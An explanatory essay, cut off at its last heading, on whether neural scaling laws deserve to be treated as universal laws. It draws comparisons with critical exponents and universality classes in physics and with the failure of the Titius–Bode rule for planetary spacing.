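# When empirical regularities in deep learning deserve to be treated as universal laws

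## What it means to treat a regularity as a law

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from data. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of them. Training changes the parameters little by little until the network does well at some objective, which for a language model is predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. No theory yet predicts a network's performance from its design alone, so researchers train many networks, plot the results and look for patterns.

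Some patterns in deep learning are surprisingly clean, and researchers call many of them laws and a few of them universal laws. A regularity is a pattern in measurements, whether or not anyone knows why it holds. Calling it a law adds the claim that it will continue to hold in cases nobody has measured. A lot of money depends on whether that claim is right, because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once and has to choose the design from smaller trials.

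### Loss, power laws and the standard formula

Loss is the average error a model makes on its training objective; for a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A power law is a relation of the form y = k·x^p. The exponent p sets how fast y changes with x, and the coefficient k sets the level. With p = −0.3, every tenfold increase in x cuts y by about half, whatever the starting value of x. Doubling k doubles y at every x without changing that rate. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which makes it easy to spot and probably makes people a little too ready to believe they have found one.

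A neural scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's loss or score and its size, data or training compute (the amount of calculation that training takes). Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on such relations and found that 45 of them put numbers on the trend with a power law. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

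L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A and B are coefficients, and a and b are exponents. The term A/N^a is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the part that comes from limited data and training. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes. E is above zero because most sentences have several plausible next words, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. Everything above E is the reducible loss.

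Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which E accounts for 1.69. Doubling the parameters would cut the size term by about a fifth, lowering the total loss by less than 0.02.

E is estimated in the fit along with the other constants, and nobody has measured it directly. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a fitted floor of 0.317 nats per byte on recent text (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), while the best model tested reached 0.334. From that measurement, we know only that the floor is no higher than 0.334.

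The formula also has scope conditions, the stated circumstances in which someone claims a regularity holds. Hoffmann and colleagues' conditions covered over 400 transformers (the network design behind most language models) with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, mostly of web text and books.

### Directions of generalisation

Any interesting use of a formula goes beyond the models behind it, and it can do so in several directions.

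Scaling laws are usually extrapolated to larger scale. Li and colleagues found no consensus on over how many orders of magnitude this stays accurate, and only 13 of the 51 papers they reviewed trained any model above 2 billion parameters. The obvious check is to fit the formula without the largest runs and then measure its error on them. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) includes held-out points of this kind in every plot. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the standard formula this way, the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs widened.

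A regularity may also extend to models with a different architecture or different training data. The literature disagrees about what a better architecture changes. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which architectural improvements shifted only the irreducible loss, and later work suggesting that they change more than that.

For claims about the inside of a network, whether a regularity holds in other layers is a separate question. Loss is one number for the whole network, so a scaling law for loss doesn't show whether a pattern in the weights of the third layer also appears in the thirtieth.

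People care about whether a model can answer questions or write code, and loss is at best a proxy for that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark jumps, and that scores on a multiple-choice test can plateau while the loss is still improving.

Finally, someone may extend a trend to later dates. The date is a proxy for whatever drove the trend, such as spending, chips and new training methods, so a line through the best models of the past five years will continue only if those drivers do too.

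Evidence for one of these directions is not evidence for another. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and the best model size grew with compute at almost the same rate on both. This is evidence that the regularity extends to other data. But they also noticed a slight bend in the relation between compute and lowest loss, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones. The agreement across data sets did not show that the same relation would hold across scales.

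### Strengths of claim

The range of cases a law covers is separate from how much is claimed about them, so two researchers can both say that a scaling law "holds" for a new kind of model and mean different things.

The weakest claim is that a fitted curve passes close to the measured points. Such a fit summarises a regime, as *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, and does not by itself identify a mechanism.

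Finding the same functional form elsewhere is more informative. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fitted a power law plus a constant to older, mostly simpler methods working on spreadsheet-like data, and all 1,648 fits converged. But convergence only means that the fitting procedure settled on an answer, and each fit had three adjustable numbers and seven data points. A fit to a smoothly falling curve that levels off will usually converge. The form does exclude some curves, such as those in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) that fall, rise and then fall again. However, sharing a form does not constrain the rate of improvement.

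*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) describes one scaling regime with a universal exponent and one without. If the network stays at a fixed size and the data grow without limit, the loss approaches a limiting value, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. The exponent has size 1 whatever the architecture or data set, because the leading correction close to a smooth limit is proportional to one over the amount of data. If the network is instead far larger than the data require, the exponent usually lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data.

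The claim that whole curves coincide is even stronger than the claim that exponents match, because a curve also has bends and a place where it flattens. If curves from different networks fall on top of one another after each curve's axes are rescaled, these features match as well as the exponent. Physicists call this data collapse, and they look for it, along with shared exponents, before they put different systems in one universality class.

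The strongest claim adds a mechanism that explains when the regularity holds. Bahri and colleagues offer one for the exponents that vary. Photographs have thousands of pixels but differ from one another in far fewer independent ways; call that number d. Suppose a network uses extra data to divide this d-dimensional space into smaller regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions then takes 2^d times as much data, so the exponent should be proportional to 1/d. Unlike a fitted curve, this account implies in advance which changes should affect the exponents. In their experiments, merging the image labels into broader categories did not change the exponents, while changing the images or adding noise changed them a lot. The predicted relation held in artificial tasks with a known d but was less clear on standard image collections, so the mechanism is promising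 but still some way from established.

Calling a regularity a law is different from calling it universal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups neural scaling laws with those of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke as simple empirical laws, and discusses universal phenomena under a separate heading. That seems the right place for scaling laws. Hooke's law, which says that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it, is good physics even though it fails when the load is too heavy.

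### Two fits that agree and then part

A good fit is weak evidence that a regularity is a law. Suppose the true relation between loss and some measure of scale x is L = 1.7 + 2.3·x^−0.3, with an irreducible loss of 1.7. A researcher who has never heard of irreducible loss measures at x = 1 and x = 10 and draws a pure power law through the two points. The resulting curve, L = 4·x^−0.147, fits both measurements but has no term for the irreducible loss.

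| x | True loss | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.85 | 1.03 |

Between x = 1 and x = 10 the curves differ by at most about 1.5 percent, which ordinary noise could hide. At x = 100 the power law underestimates the loss by a tenth. Near x = 340 it drops below the floor of 1.7, and beyond that it predicts losses that no model can reach. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that a straight line on logarithmic axes is a fair approximation only far above the floor.

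The exponents also differ, at 0.147 and 0.3, even though the measurements are the same. An error in the floor causes an error in the exponent, so anyone comparing exponents across papers first has to check what each paper assumed about E.

Knowing the right form helps less than one would hope. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, kept the floor in the formula and asked how far apart two good fits could be. On artificial data, they found two fits whose errors were both within 1 percent of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four sets of real training runs from earlier papers, they compared every fit they could find that was at least as good as the one the standard procedure returns, and the estimates differed by 14-fold to 146-fold. Part of the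 spread on real data arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit, but that does not explain the spread on artificial data, where both fits were close to the best possible.

### Laws and accidents

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two claims disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from experience requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we may carry over to new cases, from the rest. The researcher with two data points faces much the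 same problem. The reason to favour the curve with a floor is that text is partly unpredictable, a fact that comes from outside the data.

A generalisation can be true everywhere without being a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the claim that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter with the same claim about uranium spheres. Both are presumably true. The gold claim is true by accident, because nobody happens to have made a sphere that large, whereas a uranium sphere that size could not be built because it would set off a chain reaction well before it was finished.

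Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, classifies generalisations by how invariant they are instead of sorting them into laws and accidents. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under interventions. An intervention changes one quantity in a way that affects a second, if at all, only through the first. Barometer readings fall before storms, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm, so the relation does not hold under that intervention. Heating a gas in a sealed container does raise its pressure, as the ideal gas law implies. A relation's domain of invariance is the range of changes over which it holds, and a relation can be explanatory even if that domain is limited and it has exceptions outside it.

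A scaling law for loss looks promising by this standard because researchers can set N and D, train the model and measure L. Within the tested range, the relation is therefore more than a correlation like the one between a barometer and a storm. But an intervention must change only the variable being tested. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, normally shrinks during training on a fixed schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the training noticeably worsens the result. An experimenter who shortens the training without shortening the schedule therefore changes both the amount of data and how well the schedule matches the training length, and both affect the loss.

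Trends over time do much worse on Woodward's test, because nobody can move a model to a later year while holding money, chips and methods fixed, and see whether it improves. The date is closer to a barometer reading, which predicts storms without causing them, than to the heat applied to a gas.

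## Magnets and fluids: the physics standard for a universality class

Physicists use the word "universality" for their discovery that materials made of very different particles can follow the same power laws, with the same exponents, near phase transitions. Most familiar transitions are abrupt. Water boiling in an open pan turns into steam that is more than a thousand times less dense. Under higher pressure, water boils at a higher temperature, and its liquid and vapour differ less in density. At 374 °C, water's critical point, the two densities become equal and the distinction between liquid and vapour disappears. Physicists call a phase transition continuous when the difference between the two phases shrinks smoothly to zero.

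Magnets have continuous transitions too. In a uniaxial magnet, each atom acts as a tiny bar magnet that can point either way along one axis. When the material is cold, most atoms point the same way, so the whole piece is magnetic. Heating disturbs the alignment, and the magnetisation falls smoothly to zero at a critical temperature. In 1895 Pierre Curie noticed that magnetisation curves for nickel looked much like density curves for carbon dioxide, as Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977) recount in *Critical-point universality and fluids*.

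### Critical exponents

The order parameter is the quantity that falls to zero at the critical point. In a magnet it is the magnetisation, and in a fluid it is the difference between the density and its critical value. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature. Just below the critical temperature, the order parameter is proportional to t^β, where β is a critical exponent.

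Other properties have their own exponents. Near the critical point, a system responds very strongly to a small magnetic field or a small increase in pressure, and this response grows as t^−γ. The specific heat, which is the heat needed to warm the material by one degree, varies as t^−α. The correlation length, which is the distance over which fluctuations at different points are related, grows as t^−ν.

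For fluids very close to their critical points, Levelt Sengers and colleagues report values of β between 0.321 and 0.328. The standard model of a uniaxial magnet is the Ising model, a lattice in which every site has a "spin" that is either up or down and neighbouring spins tend to align. *Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition* (2026) gives the model's β in three dimensions as 0.326418, with an uncertainty of 2 in the last digit. The exponents agree even though fluid molecules move freely and the spins of a magnet stay on their lattice.

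The closest agreement is between real fluids and a model of a magnet, because the evidence from real magnets is less precise. *Introduction to renormalization* lists the fluorides FeF2 and MnF2 among the uniaxial magnets that share exponents, but impurities and strains in a crystal usually spoil measurements within 0.01 percent of the critical temperature.

### The prediction of one half

Physicists had a universal prediction for β long before they had the right one. Johannes van der Waals's theory of fluids and Pierre Weiss's 1907 theory of magnets both assume that each particle responds to the average effect of all the others, which is why physicists call them mean-field theories. In 1937 Lev Landau put them into one form. Below the critical temperature, the part of the free energy (the quantity that a system at a fixed temperature minimises) that depends on the order parameter m is approximately

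F = −a·t·m² + c·m⁴

where a and c are positive constants that depend on the material. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m² = a·t/2c, so m is proportional to t^(1/2). Changing the material changes a and c, which affect only the coefficient. The exponent is always one half.

Before Landau, physicists had hoped that the phase diagrams of all fluids would be essentially alike, an idea known as the principle of corresponding states (Kadanoff, 2010, *Theories of Matter*). Landau's theory applied only near a critical point, but there it covered magnets and many other systems as well as fluids.

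The predicted exponent was wrong, and there had been signs of this since 1900, when Jules Verschaffelt noted that measured exponents for fluids differed from the predicted ones. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim showed that several fluids lie on almost the same curve when each fluid's temperature and density are divided by their critical values. The lecture note *Law of corresponding states* gives the fitted gap between the liquid and vapour densities, in units of the critical density, as 3.5·t^(1/3). Near the critical point, van der Waals's equation gives 4·t^(1/2). At 1 percent below the critical temperature (t = 0.01), the fitted gap is 0.75 and the predicted gap is 0.40. At 0.01 percent below (t = 0.0001), extending both formulas gives 0.16 and 0.04, so the relative disagreement grows closer to the critical point, where Landau's approximation was meant to apply.

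Guggenheim's data therefore supported the idea that fluids share a common behavior near the critical point, but refuted the best theory of that behavior. The exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model also contradicted mean-field theory, because it gives a β of 1/8. Mean-field theories fail because they leave out fluctuations. Near a critical point, denser and thinner patches of all sizes form and dissolve, so the average density is a poor guide to what surrounds any one molecule.

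### From Widom's formula to Kadanoff's blocks

Benjamin Widom found in 1965 that a single assumption about the free energy reproduces all the known power laws. Let h be the magnetic field (in a fluid, a measure of pressure takes its place). Widom's assumption is that near the critical point the free energy per spin, f, satisfies

f(t, h) = s^−d · f(s^y·t, s^x·h)

for any scale factor s, where d is the number of dimensions and x and y are two unknown exponents. The assumption agreed well with experiments on nickel, chromium bromide and various gases, but Widom had no physical reason for it. Leo Kadanoff supplied one in 1966, and Wegner (2016), who worked in Kadanoff's group a few years later, sets out the argument in *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff*.

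We can divide the lattice of an Ising model slightly off its critical temperature into blocks s sites wide, each containing s^d spins. We then replace each block with a single new spin and choose the interaction between the new spins so that the long-distance behaviour stays the same. Measured in blocks, the correlation length of this new Ising model is shorter by a factor of s, so the model must be further from the critical point. Kadanoff assumed that a small t becomes s^y·t and a small h becomes s^x·h. Since each block stands for s^d spins, Widom's formula follows.

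The order parameter's power law follows from Widom's formula. Magnetisation is the rate at which the free energy changes with h, so differentiating the formula and setting h to zero gives m(t) = s^(x−d) · m(s^y·t). Setting the block width so that s^y·t = 1 makes the magnetisation on the right a constant, which leaves m proportional to t^((d−x)/y). So β = (d − x)/y, and similar steps give ν = 1/y, α = 2 − d/y and γ = (2x − d)/y.

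For the three-dimensional Ising model, the known exponents imply that y is about 1.59 and x about 2.48. Doubling the block width therefore triples the distance from the critical temperature and multiplies the magnetic field by 5.6. Physicists call quantities that grow in this way relevant, and an experimenter has to set each of them precisely to reach the critical point.

Other details of a material shrink under the same operation and are called irrelevant. The slowest to disappear in the Ising class shrinks as s^−0.83, a figure that Hasenbusch (2025) quotes in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*. Each doubling of s leaves 56 percent of it, so only 0.3 percent remains after ten doublings, while an initially tiny t has grown about 60,000-fold. Coarse-graining therefore removes most of the differences between materials, which is why two that differ in many ways can behave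 alike at large scales.

### Wilson's renormalization group

Kadanoff's argument did not convince everyone. Wegner recalls that after a 1970 conference on critical phenomena, a published report described the scaling laws as "in real trouble" in three dimensions, because measured exponents seemed to deviate slightly from them.

Doubts faded after Kenneth Wilson's 1971 work. Kadanoff had followed two quantities, temperature and field. Wilson let coarse-graining generate every kind of interaction among the spins and followed them all, a method physicists call the renormalization group. At the critical temperature, repeated coarse-graining brings the interactions to a fixed point, where further coarse-graining no longer changes them. A universality class consists of all the systems that end up at the same fixed point. They share exponents because the exponents depend only on how fast small deviations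 from that fixed point grow.

Wilson's method also gave approximate values for the exponents, which Kadanoff's could not do. Wilson and Michael Fisher showed that the mean-field exponents are correct above four dimensions and incorrect below. This result convinced Wegner, because a separate argument by Vitaly Ginzburg had already implied that mean-field theory should fail in three dimensions.

The fluid and the magnet share a fixed point because of a correspondence that Tsung Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang found in 1952. If an up spin stands for an occupied site and a down spin for an empty one, the Ising model becomes a crude model of a gas. Real gases lack the model's exact symmetry between occupied and empty sites, but later work showed that the asymmetry does not affect the leading power laws.

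### Relations among exponents

Two numbers, x and y, determine all four exponents, so the exponents must satisfy equations such as α + 2β + γ = 2 and α = 2 − dν. The table uses the theoretical values that Levelt Sengers and colleagues collected. Spins can point in any direction within a plane in the XY model and in any direction in space in the Heisenberg model.

| Three-dimensional theory | α | β | γ | ν | α + 2β + γ | 2 − 3ν |
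|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ising | 0.110 | 0.325 | 1.240 | 0.630 | 2.000 | 0.110 |
| XY | −0.007 | 0.346 | 1.316 | 0.669 | 2.001 | −0.007 |
| Heisenberg | −0.115 | 0.365 | 1.387 | 0.705 | 2.002 | −0.115 |

Mean-field theory satisfies α + 2β + γ = 2 even though its exponents are wrong for ordinary fluids. It does not satisfy α = 2 − 3ν, which depends on the number of dimensions. The other rows satisfy both equations, but the table lists theoretical values and Wilson's method has the equations built in, so this agreement is not evidence for the equations.

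Separate measurements can test whether the exponents are consistent with each other. Optical experiments on density profiles in fluids gave β between 0.321 and 0.328 and γ between 1.23 and 1.28, which together imply that α lies between 0.06 and 0.13. Light-scattering experiments gave ν = 0.63 ± 0.02, which implies α = 0.11 ± 0.06. The mean-field exponents would give α = 0 by the first route and α = 0.5 by the second.

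### A collapse with the wrong exponents

Widom's formula also implies data collapse. A fluid's equation of state relates three quantities, and dividing two of them by suitable powers of the third reduces that relation to a single curve. In 1967 Melville Green, Matilde Vicentini-Missoni and Anneke Levelt Sengers used this to put fluid data on one curve. An updated version covers helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water, at temperatures within 5 percent and densities within 30 percent of their critical values. Each fluid has two adjustable scale factors, but all five share the same two exponents. More recent plots follow this model, including those in which neural networks' loss curves coincide.

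But the collapse required β = 0.35, which is higher than the Ising value. For about a decade, fluids appeared to share a single curve but not to belong to the universality class that theory had assigned them to.

The explanation was that the measurements were too far from the critical point. Irrelevant quantities shrink under coarse-graining, but at any finite distance from the critical point some of their effect remains. The order parameter is then proportional to t^β·(1 + c·t^Δ + …), where Δ is close to one half and c depends on the material. Physicists call the extra terms corrections to scaling. Suppose that β = 0.326, Δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. The slope on logarithmic axes is then 0.354 at t = 0.01 and 0.329 at t = 0.0001. Data near t = 0.01 could look straight over the range of a typical experiment and still give the wrong exponent.

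Getting closer to the critical point was difficult because a fluid there is so compressible that its own weight squeezes the bottom of the sample. Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover used this effect by shining light through the fluid and working out from the interference pattern how density changed with height. Their thermostat held the temperature steady to about 20 millionths of a degree, sometimes for months. For xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride, β fell between 0.321 and 0.328. Deliberately contaminating the sulphur hexafluoride made no difference, as one would expect if impurities of that kind are irrelevant.

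The theoretical value was also changing. In 1974 David Balzarini measured β = 0.328 in a mixture of cyclohexane and aniline and published it without interpretation, because the only Ising value then available was 0.3125. Levelt Sengers and colleagues admitted that they preferred the newer value of 0.325 only because it fitted the fluid data better, which made the comparison rather circular. The modern calculation, which gives 0.3264, has since removed this circularity.

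Even specialists can get an exponent wrong by leaving a correction out of the fit. Hasenbusch simulated one version of the XY model and fitted the exponent η, which describes how correlations weaken with distance at the critical point. The fit passed the usual statistical checks and gave an estimate of 0.03863 ± 0.00005. The best estimate, from a version tuned to cancel the leading correction, is 0.03816, so the first was off by about nine times its apparent error.

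### Superfluid helium in orbit

The most precise experimental test of the theory uses liquid helium, which becomes a superfluid and flows without viscosity below about 2.2 kelvin. Its order parameter has two components, so helium should belong to the same class as the XY model. The test concerns the specific heat exponent α, which is so close to zero that the specific heat barely looks like a power law. If t is the distance from the transition temperature, moving a million times closer reduces t^−α by 16 percent when α is −0.0127 and by 19 percent when α is −0.0152.

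On Earth, the pressure at the bottom of a sample of liquid helium is higher than at the top, which smears the transition by about a millionth of a degree per centimetre of height. A very thin sample does not solve the problem, because the correlation length soon becomes comparable to its thickness. *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity* (Lipa, Nissen and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment that was run on a space shuttle in 1992 to avoid the effect of gravity, and that took measurements to within two billionths of a degree of the transition.

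They found α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. An earlier analysis of the same flight had given −0.0105 ± 0.00038, so the revision changed the value by almost six times the original error estimate. Two theoretical estimates at the time, −0.0113 and −0.0146, lay on either side of the new value.

Theory has since become much more precise. *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He* (Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues, 2006) combined simulations with series expansions. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) used the conformal bootstrap, which assumes certain symmetries at the critical point and rules out any set of exponents that would make different calculations of the same correlation disagree. *The λ-point anomaly in view of the seven-loop Hypergeometric resummation* (2020) extended the older renormalization-group series.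 Where a source gives ν, the α in the table is calculated from α = 2 − 3ν.

| Source | Method | α |
|---|---|---|
| Lipa and colleagues | Measurement in orbit | −0.0127 ± 0.0003 |
| Campostrini and colleagues | Simulation and series | −0.0151 ± 0.0003 |
| Chester and colleagues | Conformal bootstrap | −0.0153 ± 0.0003 |
| *The λ-point anomaly* | Renormalization-group series | −0.0133 ± 0.0021 |
| Hasenbusch | Simulation | −0.0152 ± 0.0001 |

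The discrepancy remains. Hasenbusch puts it at eight times the experiment's quoted error and would like to see a new analysis or experiment. The renormalization-group series is too imprecise to distinguish between the values, but Rychkov and Su (2023), in *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap*, consider the measured value decisively ruled out as the exponent of the XY class.

The error is probably in the measurement or its analysis. In *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly*, Rychkov (2020) points out that adding constraints to a bootstrap calculation can only shrink the allowed region, so the answer cannot later jump to the experimental value. The simulations reach the same answer by an unrelated method. However, nobody has found the mistake, and two of the bootstrap researchers examined the public data and saw no obvious problem with the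 fit. Rychkov also leaves open the possibility that the comparison ignores some physical effect.

Other helium experiments do not settle the disagreement. The density of the superfluid part follows a power law whose exponent should equal ν. A 1984 measurement of that exponent gave 0.6717 ± 0.0004, which matches the simulations, but a later one that Lipa and colleagues cite gave 0.6705 ± 0.0006, which is closer to the orbital result.

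None of this puts helium in a different universality class. The Ising and Heisenberg values of α are about +0.11 and −0.115, so a disagreement of 0.0025 is tiny by comparison. We can identify a disagreement that small only because both sides stated their uncertainties.

### Where the exponents change

The theory identifies most of the limits of universality. For systems with short-range forces, the class normally depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. The Ising β is 1/8 in two dimensions, 0.326 in three and 1/2 above four. The XY model has ordinary exponents in three dimensions, but in two its correlation length grows faster than any power of 1/t. The class also depends on the range of the forces. If they are weak and reach very far, each particle is affected by the average of many others, and the mean-field exponents are correct.

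The shape of the lattice does not matter. *Monte Carlo Study of the Phase Transition of the XY Model* (2026) put the spins on a diamond lattice instead of a cubic one and found good data collapse and ν = 0.671 ± 0.006, the usual XY value. But it is hard to guess which changes are harmless. If each spin can point in only five evenly spaced directions around a circle, simulations show that the model behaves at its critical point like the XY model, in which every direction is available. With four directions, Hasenbusch explains, the basic version of the model is exactly equivalent to two separate Ising models and belongs to the Ising class.

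A system can also seem to be in one class and turn out to be in another, which physicists call crossover. A Heisenberg magnet whose spins align slightly more easily along one axis has Heisenberg exponents far from the critical point and Ising exponents close to it, because this anisotropy is relevant, meaning that it grows with each coarse-graining step.

Rodney Baxter found a more serious exception in 1971 when he solved the two-dimensional eight-vertex model exactly. The model is equivalent to two Ising models coupled by a four-spin interaction of strength λ, and its critical exponents vary continuously with λ. Two such systems can therefore have the same dimension, symmetry and range of forces but different exponents.

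The renormalization group accounts for this. Under coarse-graining, λ neither grows nor shrinks, so there is a line of fixed points, one for each value of λ. Kadanoff and Wegner calculated how the exponents begin to change as λ moves away from zero. Baxter's model is therefore a counterexample to the rule that dimension, symmetry and range always fix the exponents, but it is consistent with the theory behind that rule.

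### Six tests for a universality class

The history of critical phenomena suggests six tests for any proposed universality class, including those for language models. A system can pass some tests and fail others, as the five fluids did when their data collapsed onto one curve with β = 0.35.

1. **Shared exponents.** Different systems have the same exponents within stated errors, and the errors are small enough to exclude neighbouring classes. The Ising and XY values of β differ by only 7 percent, so a measurement with a 10 percent error cannot tell them apart.
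2. **Relations among exponents.** Exponents from separate measurements satisfy the equations that the theory requires. Exponents from a single fit with the equations built in do not count.
3. **Data collapse.** Whole curves coincide after rescaling, with few adjustable factors per system and with exponents that agree with independent estimates.
4. **A mechanism that identifies which details matter.** The theory separates relevant from irrelevant quantities, and changing an irrelevant one, such as the shape of the lattice, leaves the exponents alone.
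5. **Known boundaries and corrections.** The theory specifies where the exponents should change and how measurements should deviate from the pure power law before they get there.
6. **Predictions before measurement.** Someone states the class or the exponent before the decisive data exist. Theorists had assigned fluids to the Ising class while the best measurements still disagreed, and more precise experiments then moved towards the prediction.

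## Planetary spacing, chip power and the error curve: three regularities that broke

Mean-field theory gave the wrong exponents, but it rested on an explicit assumption that physicists could later identify as the mistake. The Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets had no such assumption to examine. Johann Titius published it in 1766, and another German astronomer, Johann Bode, made it famous a few years later. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the rule is

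distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury needs an exception. The obvious value, n = −1, would put it at 0.55, so astronomers give it n = −∞, which removes the second term.

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
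| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

Bode knew of only six planets, out to Saturn, and of nothing at 2.8 astronomical units. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, very close to the next distance in the series. Bode then urged astronomers to search the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there. After these two successes, most astronomers accepted the rule.

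Neptune, discovered in 1846, was far from the distance the Titius–Bode rule predicted. Urbain Le Verrier had used that distance as a starting assumption when he calculated the planet's position in the sky from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Newton's theory of gravity was still good enough that observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of where he had calculated.

Nobody knew why the distances should double, so nobody could repair the rule or tell whether Neptune was an exception or the earlier successes were luck. Ceres also became weaker evidence for the rule when astronomers found that it was one of many asteroids, whose total mass is far smaller than any planet's.

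### Regular spacing without the rule

Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, tested how surprising the original fit was. They generated systems of nine planets at random distances and fitted each with a formula of the same type, with three adjustable constants. When planets could be arbitrarily close together, the real Solar System fitted much better than the average random one. They also tried requiring a minimum separation between planets, because planets that are too close disturb one another's orbits. With the stricter minimums, the random systems fitted about as well as ours.

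Suppose that a planet at distance r has a zone extending a fraction V of r on either side, and that neighbouring zones cannot overlap. If the planets are packed as closely as possible, each is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far out as the one before. With V = 0.2, the ratio is 1.5. Looser packing makes the ratios less even. This mechanism could plausibly produce roughly even ratios, but it does not explain why the Titius–Bode rule has a ratio of 2 or a constant of 0.4.

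The result changed when Hayes and Tremaine allowed one empty slot and up to three omitted planets in every system. The Solar System's misfit was then 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for random systems. They attribute this to the choice of exceptions, which astronomers had designed for the Solar System. That seems likely, although no statistical test can show which other exceptions astronomers would have accepted.

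The dispute continues. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026) reports roughly geometric spacing among the moons of the giant planets, and argues that random placement with a minimum separation cannot explain all the features of that spacing. But the ratios differ from those of the Solar System's planets, averaging about 1.3 for Saturn's moons from Mimas to Rhea.

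Planets around other stars allow a better test, because there are many systems and astronomers keep finding new planets in them. In the usual formula, each planet's orbital period is a fixed multiple of the previous one's, with two constants fitted separately for each star. In *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation*, Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020) took 27 systems with at least five planets, fitted the formula to four planets in each and checked it against the rest. They added empty slots where the fit was poor. The method succeeded in 21 systems, with an average error of about 10 percent.

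The standard was lenient, since it allowed an error of up to 32 percent in the period. If neighbouring slots differ by a factor of 1.5, any planet between two slots is within about 22 percent of one of them and would pass. Leniency doesn't fully explain the successes, because randomly generated systems met the standard much less often. But Lara and colleagues drew the planets in those systems independently, so the comparison may only show that real planets are rarely close together, as Hayes and Tremaine would expect.

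The formula did worse at predicting undiscovered planets. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used it to predict additional planets in dozens of systems. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for 97 of them in data from the Kepler space telescope, which detects planets passing in front of their stars, and found five. They expected about 15, or about 10 under a different assumption about planet sizes, even after allowing for the many planets that would be too small to detect or would never cross their star. They also found one planet that the formula had not predicted, and including it made a previously excellent fit much worse.

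Even the tendency towards regular spacing depends on which systems astronomers include. *Planets similar in size are often dissimilar in interior* (2025) found no correlation between neighbouring period ratios in its main sample. An earlier study found a moderate correlation after excluding pairs in which the outer period was more than four times the inner. Undetected planets could be masking some of the regularity, but the evidence so far supports a tendency in compact systems, each with its own constants, rather than a law of planetary distances.

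### Dennard scaling

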